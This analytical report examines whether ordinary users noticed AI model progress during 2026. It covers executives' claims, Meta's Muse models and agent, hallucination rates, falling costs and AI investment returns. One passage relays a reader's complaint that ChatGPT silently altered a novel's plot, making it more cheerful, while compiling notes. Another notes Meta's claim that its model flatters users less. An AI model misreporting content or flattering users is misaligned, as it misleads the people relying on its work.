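OpenAI's other publications that month defined the gap differently. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published three days before Bosworth's press briefing, describes a gap between what AI can do and the *value* people get from it. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), published on the day of the briefing, describes a gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs OpenAI's programme for governments. The differences matter because someone could use every feature of ChatGPT and get little value from it, and a country could use AI as much as its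 neighbours while all of them left most of its capabilities unused.

To measure the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces before it starts its answer. It compared people on the same $20-a-month Plus plan, who all had access to the same models. The power user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens a month as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. So power users sent more messages and asked for more thinking in each. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber.

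These figures can't show how much ordinary people are missing, because they compare users with one another, which OpenAI admits in a footnote is an imperfect stand-in for what the tools can do. A person who mostly wants recipes and help with emails uses few reasoning tokens because those requests need few. The sevenfold gap would appear whether that person was underusing a powerful tool or already had everything they wanted from it, so the main statistic for the third claim fits the second equally well.

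OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, restated the figure less precisely, writing that "frontier users use seven times the amount of intelligence than the average user", according to Fortune (2026). Her version replaced reasoning tokens with "intelligence" and the median user with the "average user".

OpenAI's figures on features that people had never tried are better evidence. Among active users of its plan for large companies, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search. These people had the tools, and many presumably had work they could have used them for. Still, more than four in five users had tried each feature at least once.

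Countries differed less in how often people asked chatbots for information than in how often they used them for coding or writing. People in Singapore, which led in coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages each as people in a typical country. The gap between leading and typical countries was two to three times for writing, but only 46% for requests for information. If people everywhere already ask chatbots for facts at similar rates, the models' unused ability lies mainly in other kinds of task, which is roughly where Bosworth placed the remaining progress.

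*Ending the Capability Overhang* also describes Mark Jeffrey, a Belgian IT professional who learned in 2024 that he had cancer. He used ChatGPT to interpret lab results and translate medical reports between English, French and Dutch. It also helped him understand the reimbursement rules for an additional treatment that his insurance at home would not cover, and he eventually collected the medicine in Germany. OpenAI chose the example to promote its product, and one patient's experience is weak evidence about most people's. But his was a personal problem, and he needed much more than a quick fact to deal with it.

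In a blog post looking ahead to 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used a similar term, "model overhang", for abilities that trained models already have but that people will only unlock later, by finding better prompts or the right uses. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* connected this with OpenAI's view. Nadella also expected attention to move in 2026 from single models to systems that coordinate several models, manage memory and use tools safely.

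At Davos, on the day of Bosworth's Axios interview, Nadella was more concerned with who benefits from AI. He said that for AI not to be a bubble, its benefits had to be "much more evenly spread" across industries and beyond rich countries (The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns*, 2026). He told company leaders to change how people work along with the technology (Angelo's *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*, 2026). He also warned that the industry could lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy if AI did not do something useful for people and communities (PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). None of this implies that everyday answers had stopped improving. Nadella was mostly addressing employers, who can redesign workflows in ways that someone using AI to plan dinner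 can't.

### Casual users and professionals

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, thought ordinary people were badly misjudging the technology. In *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay that spread widely in February, he compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid pandemic. He told The Information that he wrote it after trying to explain the situation to his parents.

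Shumer said people were missing AI's progress because most used free versions, which he described as more than a year behind the paid ones, and most asked quick questions, treating a chatbot "like Google". He advised readers to pay $20 a month, manually select the strongest model and give it real work, such as a whole contract or a messy spreadsheet.

Shumer's figure of a year is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI was offering, because free users already had the fast version of GPT-5.2, the model he named as the best choice in ChatGPT. The figure is easier to defend if he meant reasoning models, which OpenAI had first sold to subscribers in 2024 and which free users no longer got automatically.

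Shumer also made the boldest forecast of change for the general public. He wrote that technology workers had watched AI go from a useful tool to something that did their job better than they could, and that "everyone else is about to have" that experience. His main evidence was his own work. He would describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and return to find it finished and tested. He also cited the managing partner of a large law firm, who found the models significantly more capable every couple of months. Both are experts doing demanding work. The essay gives a reason to think that a lawyer will notice progress when drafting a counterproposal, but hardly any reason to think that the same lawyer will notice it when asking about houseplants. Shumer would probably agree, and say that people should also use AI for harder tasks.

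Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team and a former director of AI at Tesla, said in April 2026 that two groups of people were talking past each other. One group had tried a free chatbot at some point and remembered its mistakes, while the other paid for the best coding agents and used them professionally. He argued that both were right about what they had seen. ChatGPT's free voice mode could "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's top paid coding agent spent an hour successfully reorganising an entire program.

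Willison (2026), who quoted the post on his blog, added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT. When he asked it for the date of its latest training data, it gave April 2024. Chatbots can be wrong about this, but if this one was right, people speaking to ChatGPT in spring 2026 were using a model of the GPT-4o era. The way they used ChatGPT wasn't at fault, since they had reasonably assumed that the microphone button would give them the current model.

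Karpathy's explanation of the gap between the groups doesn't fit neatly into any of the four claims. He wrote that ordinary requests for search, writing and advice had not improved as dramatically as programming, mathematics and research, and he gave two causes. The first was that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a program but not with a letter of condolence. The second was that businesses pay more for technical abilities, so AI companies assign more of their staff to them.

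If Karpathy is right, everyday answers improve slowly partly because developers concentrate on other things, and less because the answers are already close to perfect. A company that put enough effort into everyday requests could then still produce an improvement that people notice, whereas effort would achieve little if the answers had almost no room to improve. The Google study of Fitbit users supports him, at least for health, since better instructions alone made an old model more accurate.

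### Bosworth's fuller argument in July 2026

Six months after Davos, Bosworth explained to Kantrowitz the reasoning that the January reports had summarized in a sentence or two. The conversation is also the best source for his own words, because Kantrowitz published it as a lightly edited Q&A.

Bosworth expected models' raw intelligence to keep growing. "I really believe in scaling laws," he said, referring to the observation that models become more capable fairly predictably as developers add computing power. But he said human tasks "don't have infinite intelligence demands", and many need only what he called conventional levels of intelligence. The same phrase appears in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), a separate transcript of the recording.

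He concluded from this that developers should train one very capable and expensive model, then use it to produce smaller ones that are cheaper and faster. Software would choose among them for each task and use the expensive model only when necessary. He pointed out that coding tools such as Claude Code already switch between models, and that Google's Gemini passes requests for pictures to a specialised image model. A person using such a product may never know that a new flagship model has been released, particularly if none of their requests needs it.

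Bosworth therefore expected consumers to stop caring whether a model was "4.7 or 4.8", just as they don't care which database a website runs on. "The model itself isn't the value," he said. He took the industry's habit of talking about models as a sign that it was paying too little attention to how people would benefit.

Kantrowitz then asked why consumer AI had been so slow to take off, and Bosworth turned to the fourth claim. He said that few people will put up with the trouble of making a new technology work, and that most are "living their lives successfully without this tool". He had built an AI agent for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat. "She never uses it," he said. She asks him to do things instead, and he passes her requests to the agent. He said search, research and funny images were easy enough for people to understand, but for most of daily life AI was still "too fussy"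 and did not create enough value.

This is a change of emphasis from January. At Davos, by Dastin's account, models that could answer a family's questions were a reason to bring products to market. By July the models were still good enough for many tasks, but the products had become the obstacle. On this view, ordinary users who see little progress need someone to build a tool that fits into their lives, and a smarter model alone would not help them much.

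Models and products are less separate than Bosworth made them sound, though. One fault he listed in home-made agents was that they "drift over time", meaning that they gradually stop doing what their owner set them up to do. That is at least partly a weakness of the model. Rare mistakes add up over many steps, so a more reliable model would remove some of the fuss. Bosworth partly accepted this when he said that great models were necessary but not sufficient.

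His premise also depends on what counts as a human task. Finding a 5-kilometre run nearby this weekend, one of the examples from the interview, needs little intelligence. People less often face problems at home such as deciding whether to accept an insurer's settlement or working out why a child has fallen behind at school, but these can use all the intelligence a model has.

OpenAI had arrived at a similar position by the start of the year. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, a post on the company's plans, Fidji Simo wrote that "raw intelligence won't be enough" and that the leader in AI would be whichever company turned research into useful products. She thought models were already far ahead of most people's experience of them, but she expected consumers to see a large change. She promised that within the year ChatGPT would change from a chatbot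 into a "super-assistant" that remembers a user's goals and gets things done without waiting for instructions.

Some replies under the post raised more basic problems. One reader had asked ChatGPT to compile notes on a novel and found that it had made the plot more cheerful without saying so. In the notes, a war-weary population was now holding parades. A single complaint proves little, but compiling notes is an ordinary request, and this user clearly did not think chat was saturated.

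### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke together at Davos in a session called *The Day After AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at almost any mental task. The World Economic Forum published an automatic transcript of the session.

Amodei had predicted a year earlier that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He now said that this prediction would not turn out to be "that far off". Some of his engineers no longer wrote any code, and he thought models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He expected progress to speed up because models also help build their successors. Hassabis was more cautious. He still estimated a 50% chance of human-level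 AI by the end of the decade and thought one or two ingredients might be missing, such as the ability to come up with a good scientific question.

Both rejected the first claim, and the 2026 test results support them. Neither forecast contradicts Bosworth, who also thinks models will keep improving. Hassabis gave the same reason as Karpathy for uneven progress, saying that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because the output can be verified.

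Hassabis, who heads a leading laboratory, also used the phrase "capability overhang", saying that even the people building these systems were too busy to explore everything that today's models and products could do. He advised undergraduates to become extremely skilled with tools that almost everyone could use nearly for free. He was therefore making the third claim on the same stage where he described remarkable progress.

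Amodei's view conflicts with Bosworth's mainly over what makes a company succeed. Amodei said that the future belonged to companies led by researchers "who focus on the models", and he counted Google's AI research among them. He added that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year as its models improved, from $1 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025. This growth is strong evidence that some customers value better models, but it doesn't show that families would pay more for better answers. By Bosworth's account, Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Altman had said that businesses were the customers who still wanted more intelligence.

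Amodei did expect ordinary people to feel the effects, mainly through their jobs. He repeated his warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. A person could lose work to a model that is very good at spreadsheets and still see no difference in how the free chatbot on their phone answers everyday questions.

### Does it suit Meta to play models down?

Shumer wrote that some of those who doubt AI's progress have "an incentive to downplay what's happening". He did not name Meta, but Bosworth is an obvious candidate because Meta trailed in models, and a company in that position gains if people believe that models no longer matter much.

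But leaders of companies with top models said similar things, so the idea is probably not just an excuse. The best example is Hassabis, who spoke of an overhang when Google was ahead. He had just told the audience that Gemini 3 had put the company back near the top of the leaderboards. Altman is a weaker example than he first appears, because both of his remarks played down something on which OpenAI was under pressure. The one in August followed a disappointing launch. When he said in December that consumers did not want more IQ, OpenAI had just declared an internal emergency, "Code Red", in response to Gemini 3, according to Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*.

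Nearly all the other speakers had commercial interests too, so motive is a poor way to decide who was right. Anthropic, which was raising money at the time, gains if investors believe that the best model wins. OpenAI gains if people who already have ChatGPT decide they should use it more, and its report on the overhang also offers governments training schemes and partnerships. Microsoft sells AI tools to the companies that Nadella was urging to reorganise.

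Meta's interests help in judging which of Bosworth's statements deserve more trust. His claim that "the model itself isn't the value" suits Meta, so it needs support from other sources. His admission that consumer AI is too fussy deserves more trust because it is awkward for an executive whose company claims products as its strength. The story about his wife is even more awkward, since the agent she ignores runs in Meta's own messaging app.

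Meta's spending on Wang and the new laboratory also suggests that its leaders care a great deal about models. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta, which rents its rivals' models, still wanted a competitive one of its own because having one to fall back on limits "how much rent somebody can charge you".

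## What improvements did ordinary users get during the rest of 2026?

The most visible improvement for ordinary users in 2026 was that assistants began to carry out tasks for them. Meta's agent, Muse, shops, books travel and sends email, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks of its launch. Answers to everyday questions also improved, though less visibly, mostly because cheap models began to make fewer mistakes.

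### Meta's models from April to October

Meta's new laboratory released its first model less than three months after Bosworth spoke in Davos. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated 8 April, described a reasoning model that could use tools and take in images as well as text.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* claimed major gains in coding and in operating a computer. Deutscher (2026) explained in *Meta launches flagship Muse Spark 1.1 model with multi-agent upgrades* that a main agent plans a long job and hands parts of it to subagents. As the work piles up, the model compresses its earlier notes in a way that is meant to keep the important details. It scored 72.2 on the programming test Vibe Code Bench, more than 50 points above Meta's previous flagship.

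For someone who doesn't program, this meant the model could place a restaurant order or turn a video of an old bicycle into a sales listing. *Meta发布多模态推理模型Muse Spark 1.1，强化AI智能体任务能力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Meta also said the new version made up fewer facts and flattered users less. The model still trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests of computer use, coding and long documents. In the Meta AI app, it was available through a "Thinking" mode, and ChatGPT users had largely ignored a similar option when they had to select it themselves.

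The larger change for consumers was Muse, an agent that Meta launched on 8 September and gave the same name as its model family. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse* that the agent "actually does the work" as well as answering questions. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. A user might ask it to find a cheaper washing machine. Muse makes a plan, asks for approval and does the job in its own browser, while a second agent, Sentinel, checks that it does nothing the user hasn't approved. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, reported these safeguards and said the agent ran on Muse Spark, the line of models Meta had introduced in April.

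Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called Meta's first frontier model, arrived on 12 October. Nusca (2026), in *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta*, described it as bigger and smarter than Muse Spark, and therefore slower. He said it could, for example, help ordinary people by working through an insurance claim, explaining a lease or building a mobile app for a small business. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) emphasised "Active Memory", which means carrying facts about a user between conversations and recognising when they matter, and "Active Focus", which means trying another approach when the first one fails.

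Both would help with an insurance claim, which can take weeks and involves details that people forget. But developers and subscribers to Meta's coding tool got Muse Wonder first. Paying subscribers to the Muse agent were to get it next, and everyone else was to get specialised models developed with Muse Wonder's help at some later date. Free users therefore got little direct benefit from Muse Wonder in 2026.

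Karpathy had argued that everyday answers improve slowly because companies concentrate on programming and mathematics. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full, the most capable version, with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had concentrated on in post-training and tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the second group than one would predict from its score on the first group and Muse Spark's results on both. If Meta's result holds more generally, a larger model can improve on tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and some of those may be everyday ones. However, Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared only its own models.

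### How many people used Muse

Zuckerberg gave the usage figures to financial analysts on 21 October. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. The payment company Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week. The average includes travel, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the call, so a few flights may have raised the average.

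The 10 million people Zuckerberg counted had set up Muse. Osmonbekov's headline described them as using it, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case*, described them as downloading it. Zuckerberg said that "about 25%" of the 10 million used Muse on any given day, which is roughly 2.5 million daily users in two countries with some 380 million inhabitants.

A quarter is a respectable share for an agent, since few people need to book a trip every day. Zuckerberg said it was more than twice the level at which Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had started. But Hutchinson also cited figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that user retention dipped significantly. The early figures don't show how many people will still be using Muse after a year. They also don't show how often it bought the right thing, which may matter more because Muse spends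 its users' money.

Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that the technology site Android Authority had found Muse "surprisingly useful in practice".

Muse addresses Bosworth's complaint in July that home-made agents were too fussy for most people. Users don't have to install anything on their own computers or write instructions for connecting services. Zuckerberg told the analysts that Muse had gone from an idea on a whiteboard to a finished product in about eight months, which would put its beginnings around January 2026. At about that time, Bosworth was telling reporters in Davos that the next two years would be important for bringing consumer products to market, and events so far have supported that prediction.

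Most users pay nothing for this convenience, but it has drawbacks. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Osmonbekov pointed out that this would give Meta more influence over which sellers people discover, and a user who asks for the best washing machine cannot easily check whether a fee affected the choice. The effect on privacy is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, reported Meta's promise to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. On the October call, Zuckerberg said users could also connect Muse to Meta's other services to personalise their content and advertisements. The two statements are compatible if users can really choose whether to connect them, so much depends on how Meta presents that choice.

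### Is the model the product?

In July Bosworth had said that the model itself was not the value. Three months later his colleagues Zuckerberg and Wang made nearly the opposite case in a podcast interview on the day Muse Wonder came out. One chapter of the recording, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), is titled "Why the model is the product", though that wording is the podcast's. The interviewer, Stripe co-founder John Collison, was a friendly one, since his company handles Muse's payments.

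Zuckerberg argued that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents", and that a general-purpose model may be excellent at mathematics but poor at the mix of skills an assistant needs. His example was understanding images and video, which he considered disproportionately important for what people do with Meta's services. On the October call he concluded that a company has to train its own models to give users the best experience.

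For example, his favourite use of Muse is as a mixed martial arts coach. During the one-minute breaks between rounds, Muse pulls still frames from his gym cameras' video, judges his balance and hip position, and gives him advice. The advice took 30 seconds at first, and he kept telling Muse to speed itself up. Muse writes the code for all this without showing it to him. A well-designed app could not make up for a model that couldn't see he had too much weight on his back leg.

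However, Zuckerberg said he had done the same thing with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, before Muse was working. So this use did not depend on a model that Meta had trained from start to finish. Muse made it available to people who would never install OpenClaw. Wang's favourite use, having Muse buy increasingly obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan, needs reliable ordering more than exceptional intelligence.

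The order of events also supports Bosworth's remark. Muse was already near the top of the App Store during its first five weeks, when it ran on the Muse Spark line. Most of the 10 million people presumably signed up without waiting for a frontier model. Zuckerberg told the analysts that Muse Wonder had since improved Muse's answers, usage and retention. But he was speaking nine days after the model's launch, and Meta had planned to give it first to subscribers, who probably use the agent more than others anyway.

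Still, Muse could hardly have worked without earlier progress in models, because an agent that controls a browser depends on the computer skills that Meta had improved in July. Bosworth had accepted that great models were necessary, so he and Zuckerberg disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Bosworth was talking about what users care about, and a user ordering tea doesn't care which version of Muse Spark places the order, while Zuckerberg was talking about what a company must control to build the service. Both can be right, although Zuckerberg also had to justify spending more than $100 billion in a year on data centres and equipment.

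### Better models, better products and lower prices

ChatGPT's users gained in several ways during the year, and the table compares the main changes with Meta's. The last column is a judgement, because companies often change the model, the product and the price at the same time.

| Change | When in 2026 | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| New image generator in ChatGPT | April | Better model |
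| Medical records in ChatGPT for American adults | July | Better product |
| Fewer factual errors on ChatGPT's free tier, with GPT-5.6 Luna | August | Better small model |
| Unlimited text chats on ChatGPT's free tier | August | Lower price |
| Muse agent | September | Better product, on an existing line of models |
| Muse Wonder in the Muse agent, for subscribers first | From October | Better model |

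Only one row in the table describes better answers to questions people were already asking. The image generator, the medical records and Muse let people make new kinds of requests.

In spring 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode apparently still ran on an old model. OpenAI could have improved it a great deal without new research by switching to a better model that already existed.

Google's clearest gain was in its model. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's blind votes in November and did well on a test that matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot for facts.

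### How often models guess

When a chatbot does not know something, it can admit this or make up an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the difference with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed:

guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

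The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". Its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* listed rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, a model with a guessing rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer 16 times. A model with a rate of 4% would give about 2 wrong answers and decline 38 times. The second model is much better for someone checking whether two medicines are safe together, although both give the same number of correct answers.

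The rate does not give the total number of mistakes, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. A model that knew 90 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59% of the rest would make about 6 mistakes, while one that knew 40 and guessed on 11% of the rest would make about 7. So the figures don't prove that Gemini gives fewer wrong answers overall. They also cover expensive settings that most free users never see. In addition, a chatbot that can search the web has less need to guess.

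They do show that the leading models still differed greatly in a quality that matters for plain factual questions. If models had little left to gain on such questions, they would probably be more alike. A company could make its chatbot noticeably safer for everyday use by training it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, even without teaching it new facts.

Users may not appreciate Gemini 4 Carbon's restraint, since "I don't know" is a disappointing reply and a confident, made-up answer can look like a good one. But the model still took first place in Arena's votes. OpenAI's models can improve on the requests that ChatGPT's users have flagged and still guess a lot on a hard test.

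### What falling costs mean for free users

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If an answer of a certain quality costs c today, its cost after t years would be

cost = c / 13^t

At that pace, the cost halves roughly every three months and falls to a tenth in about 11 months. An answer that cost 2 cents in January 2026 would cost about 0.15 cents a year later.

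Costs can fall much faster in individual cases. In Epoch's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a rate of 13-fold a year.

Lower costs matter most on the free tier, where the company pays for every answer. When an answer costs a thirteenth as much, a company can give free users what only subscribers had a year earlier, without spending more. Free users then get improvements that reached the best models some time ago. These improvements may be just as useful to them, but they don't appear in headlines about the newest model.

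Some of the savings come from small models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Muse Ember on 9 November as a model for routine steps that agents repeat often, such as calling a tool or finding a figure in a long document. Meta said it matched the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, although Ember's costs were estimates. Subscribers also benefit from savings. Artificial Analysis found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

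Muse shows how much cost still limits what ordinary users get. Zuckerberg said it used so much computing power that Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. He expected it to become at least ten times as efficient within a year, which is slightly slower than Epoch's trend. For someone in Brazil or India, where Meta's apps are very popular, a lower running cost would matter more than any other improvement, and a more intelligent model might even delay it.

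However, companies don't have to pass savings on to users. OpenAI withdrew automatic switching to its reasoning model from free users in December 2025, when costs were already falling fast. Companies can also spend the savings on agents, which may take dozens of steps where a chatbot gives one answer. Epoch's estimate is based on benchmark scores, and a cheaper model with the same score may not write an equally good letter to a landlord.

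### Progress at the frontier

Outside everyday use, AI made major advances in 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day.

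These results rule out the simplest explanation for small everyday gains, that AI as a whole was slowing down. They also make Newport's plateau argument of August 2025 look much weaker, at least as a forecast of what models would be able to do. The results fit the ceiling effect well, since a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can't improve on the answer earlier models already gave about how long to boil an egg.

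Mathematics also has the advantage that Karpathy and Hassabis described, since a computer can check a proof but not advice about a quarrel with a sister. The gains in mathematics therefore don't mean that everyday advice will soon improve as much.

### Did people notice?

Zuckerberg offered one sign that ordinary users got better answers. According to 东方财富网's translation of the October call, he said that time spent per person in Meta AI, the company's chatbot, had doubled since Meta's new models began to arrive in April. He counted this separately from Muse. People probably would not have doubled their use if the answers had not improved. But Meta's Llama models had been weak, so its users had more to gain than people who already had ChatGPT or Gemini, and Meta may also have made the chatbot more prominent in its apps. More time also doesn't always mean better answers, since someone who gets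 the right answer at once spends less time in the chatbot.

Arena's blind votes better show the pace among the best models. In the February table described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 199 points above the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a gain of about 75 points a year. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41 points above Gemini 3 Pro's February score. At the earlier pace, a leading model would win about 61% of comparisons with one a year older, by the site's formula, and now it would win about 56%.

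So the gains that voters noticed seem to have shrunk, which fits The Decoder's paraphrase of Bosworth. The evidence is thin, because it rests on three models and two tables nine months apart, and Arena recalculates its ratings as new votes come in. A 41-point lead is an improvement, but it doesn't suggest a large one, since a voter would still choose the older model's answer in about 44% of comparisons.

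Dastin's version of the remark has held up better than The Decoder's headline. Models could already handle many family questions in January, and most later improvements were in harder requests or longer tasks. But both versions needed a qualification about mistakes. According to OpenAI's own test, free ChatGPT users got far fewer faulty answers after the move to GPT-5.6 Luna, though many of them won't have noticed.

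Muse fits badly with the headline that big leaps for everyday users may be over. An agent that compares prices, buys the washing machine and puts the delivery date in the calendar is a bigger change than a slightly better answer about washing machines. But most everyday users had not taken up Muse, though they could have. Only about one person in 40 in the United States and Canada had set it up by late October, and three-quarters of those did not use it on a given day.

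No one yet knows whether they would be better off for taking it. The most useful evidence would come from a trial like the one at Oxford. Some people would run a month's errands with an agent and others would run them in their usual way, and researchers would compare the time each group spent, the prices they paid and the number of parcels they had to send back.

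## Does the case for huge AI investment survive if everyday users notice less?

The case can survive if businesses pay for improvements that everyday users don't notice. In the third quarter of 2026, about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth came from business customers. But OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in. AI investment could also benefit society without repaying the people who financed it.

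### What Bosworth expected to pay off

According to The Decoder, Bosworth believes the industry's massive investments will eventually pay off because specialised uses continue to see gains. The article's writer inferred that reason and does not quote Bosworth giving it.

Bosworth made a different argument in other quotations that Axios printed from the same interview. He compared AI to railways and telecom fibre, and said that people had "ended up feeling great about" all such building booms. In his view, "consumers and societies are ultimately the beneficiaries" of the rush for electricity, data centres and chips. He also expected "winners and losers" among the companies, as a second Axios article reported, and acknowledged that many would not last long enough to see the rewards.

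By his account, the public benefits and some investors lose their money. The Decoder's sentence doesn't specify who would earn the money. It also omits that better legal analysis repays an investor only if customers pay more for it than it costs to provide. Models kept improving at legal and medical work in 2026, but that alone doesn't show whether the spending was wise.

### What happened with the railways

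The difference between a benefit to users and a profit for investors comes down to price. If a service is worth V to a customer, sells for P and costs C to provide, then

customer's gain = V − P

company's gain = P − C

Suppose a small landlord uses a chatbot to draft a contract instead of paying a solicitor $300. She pays $20 for the draft, which costs the chatbot company $8 to produce. She gains $280 and the company gains $12. If a rival forces the price down to $9, she gains $291 and the company gains $1. The total gain is $292 either way, but at the lower price the company has only $1 to put towards its data centres and training the model.

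American railways had cut their customers' cost of moving goods overland by almost 90% by the late nineteenth century, according to the Bush Center's *Connecting and opening up the nation through infrastructure investment*. The Erie Canal, which opened in 1825, had already lowered regional shipping costs by more than three-quarters, and by 1852 grain shipments from the Midwest had grown tenfold.

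The record for investors looks less impressive. The Diff's *AWS for Industry, But Better* attributes the American rail network to over-optimism, bad math, market manipulation and corruption, and considers the country lucky to have inherited it. Some railways did become very valuable, and the industry made up about two-thirds of the stock market in 1900. The country now has basically three listed railway companies, together worth about as much as Coca-Cola.

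This history supports what Bosworth said about society and about companies failing. It is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because a railway line can carry freight for decades after its first owner goes bankrupt, while AI chips lose their value much sooner as newer ones do the same work for less. Data centres' buildings and power connections last longer than the chips. Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, made a similar point at Axios House when he said that a bubble that revived the power sector would be "a net positive for all of us".

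### Who pays for AI

OpenAI told investors that its revenue had risen nearly 50% in a quarter to $10 billion, helped by demand for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports the split between businesses and consumers given by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. The table gives only the total for Anthropic.

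| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | about $5 billion | up 20% |
| OpenAI, businesses | about $5 billion | doubled |
| Anthropic, all customers | $17 billion | up 47% |

These growth rates imply that business customers added about $2.5 billion to OpenAI's quarterly revenue and consumers about $0.8 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went slightly further than Friar, saying businesses now provided more than half of the total (吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*).

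Anthropic took in more revenue than OpenAI, although far fewer consumers use its chatbot. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The company wants Claude to move beyond answering questions and writing code, towards millions of autonomous agents working on assignments that last for weeks. It plans to sell that work to companies, so the plan hardly depends on whether everyday users notice that a new model gives them better recipes.

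The gap between the two companies is probably smaller than the table shows, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That loss is small for a company of its size, and Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

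Consumers were still paying, however. OpenAI had almost 100 million paying users in the third quarter, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Wildeford had estimated only 12 to 14 million in August 2025. The two figures may count different things, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. OpenAI gained about 22 million paying users in a single quarter, an increase of roughly 28%, while consumer revenue rose by 20%. Revenue may have grown more slowly because many of the new subscribers chose a cheaper plan or joined too late in the quarter to pay for all of it.

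So people may pay for things like higher limits, image generation or an agent that can do a job for them, rather than for better answers to everyday questions. Most users still pay nothing, and OpenAI's consumer revenue comes to about $1.40 a month for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. That includes advertising revenue, which reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after OpenAI introduced ads.

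### What Meta needs from its users

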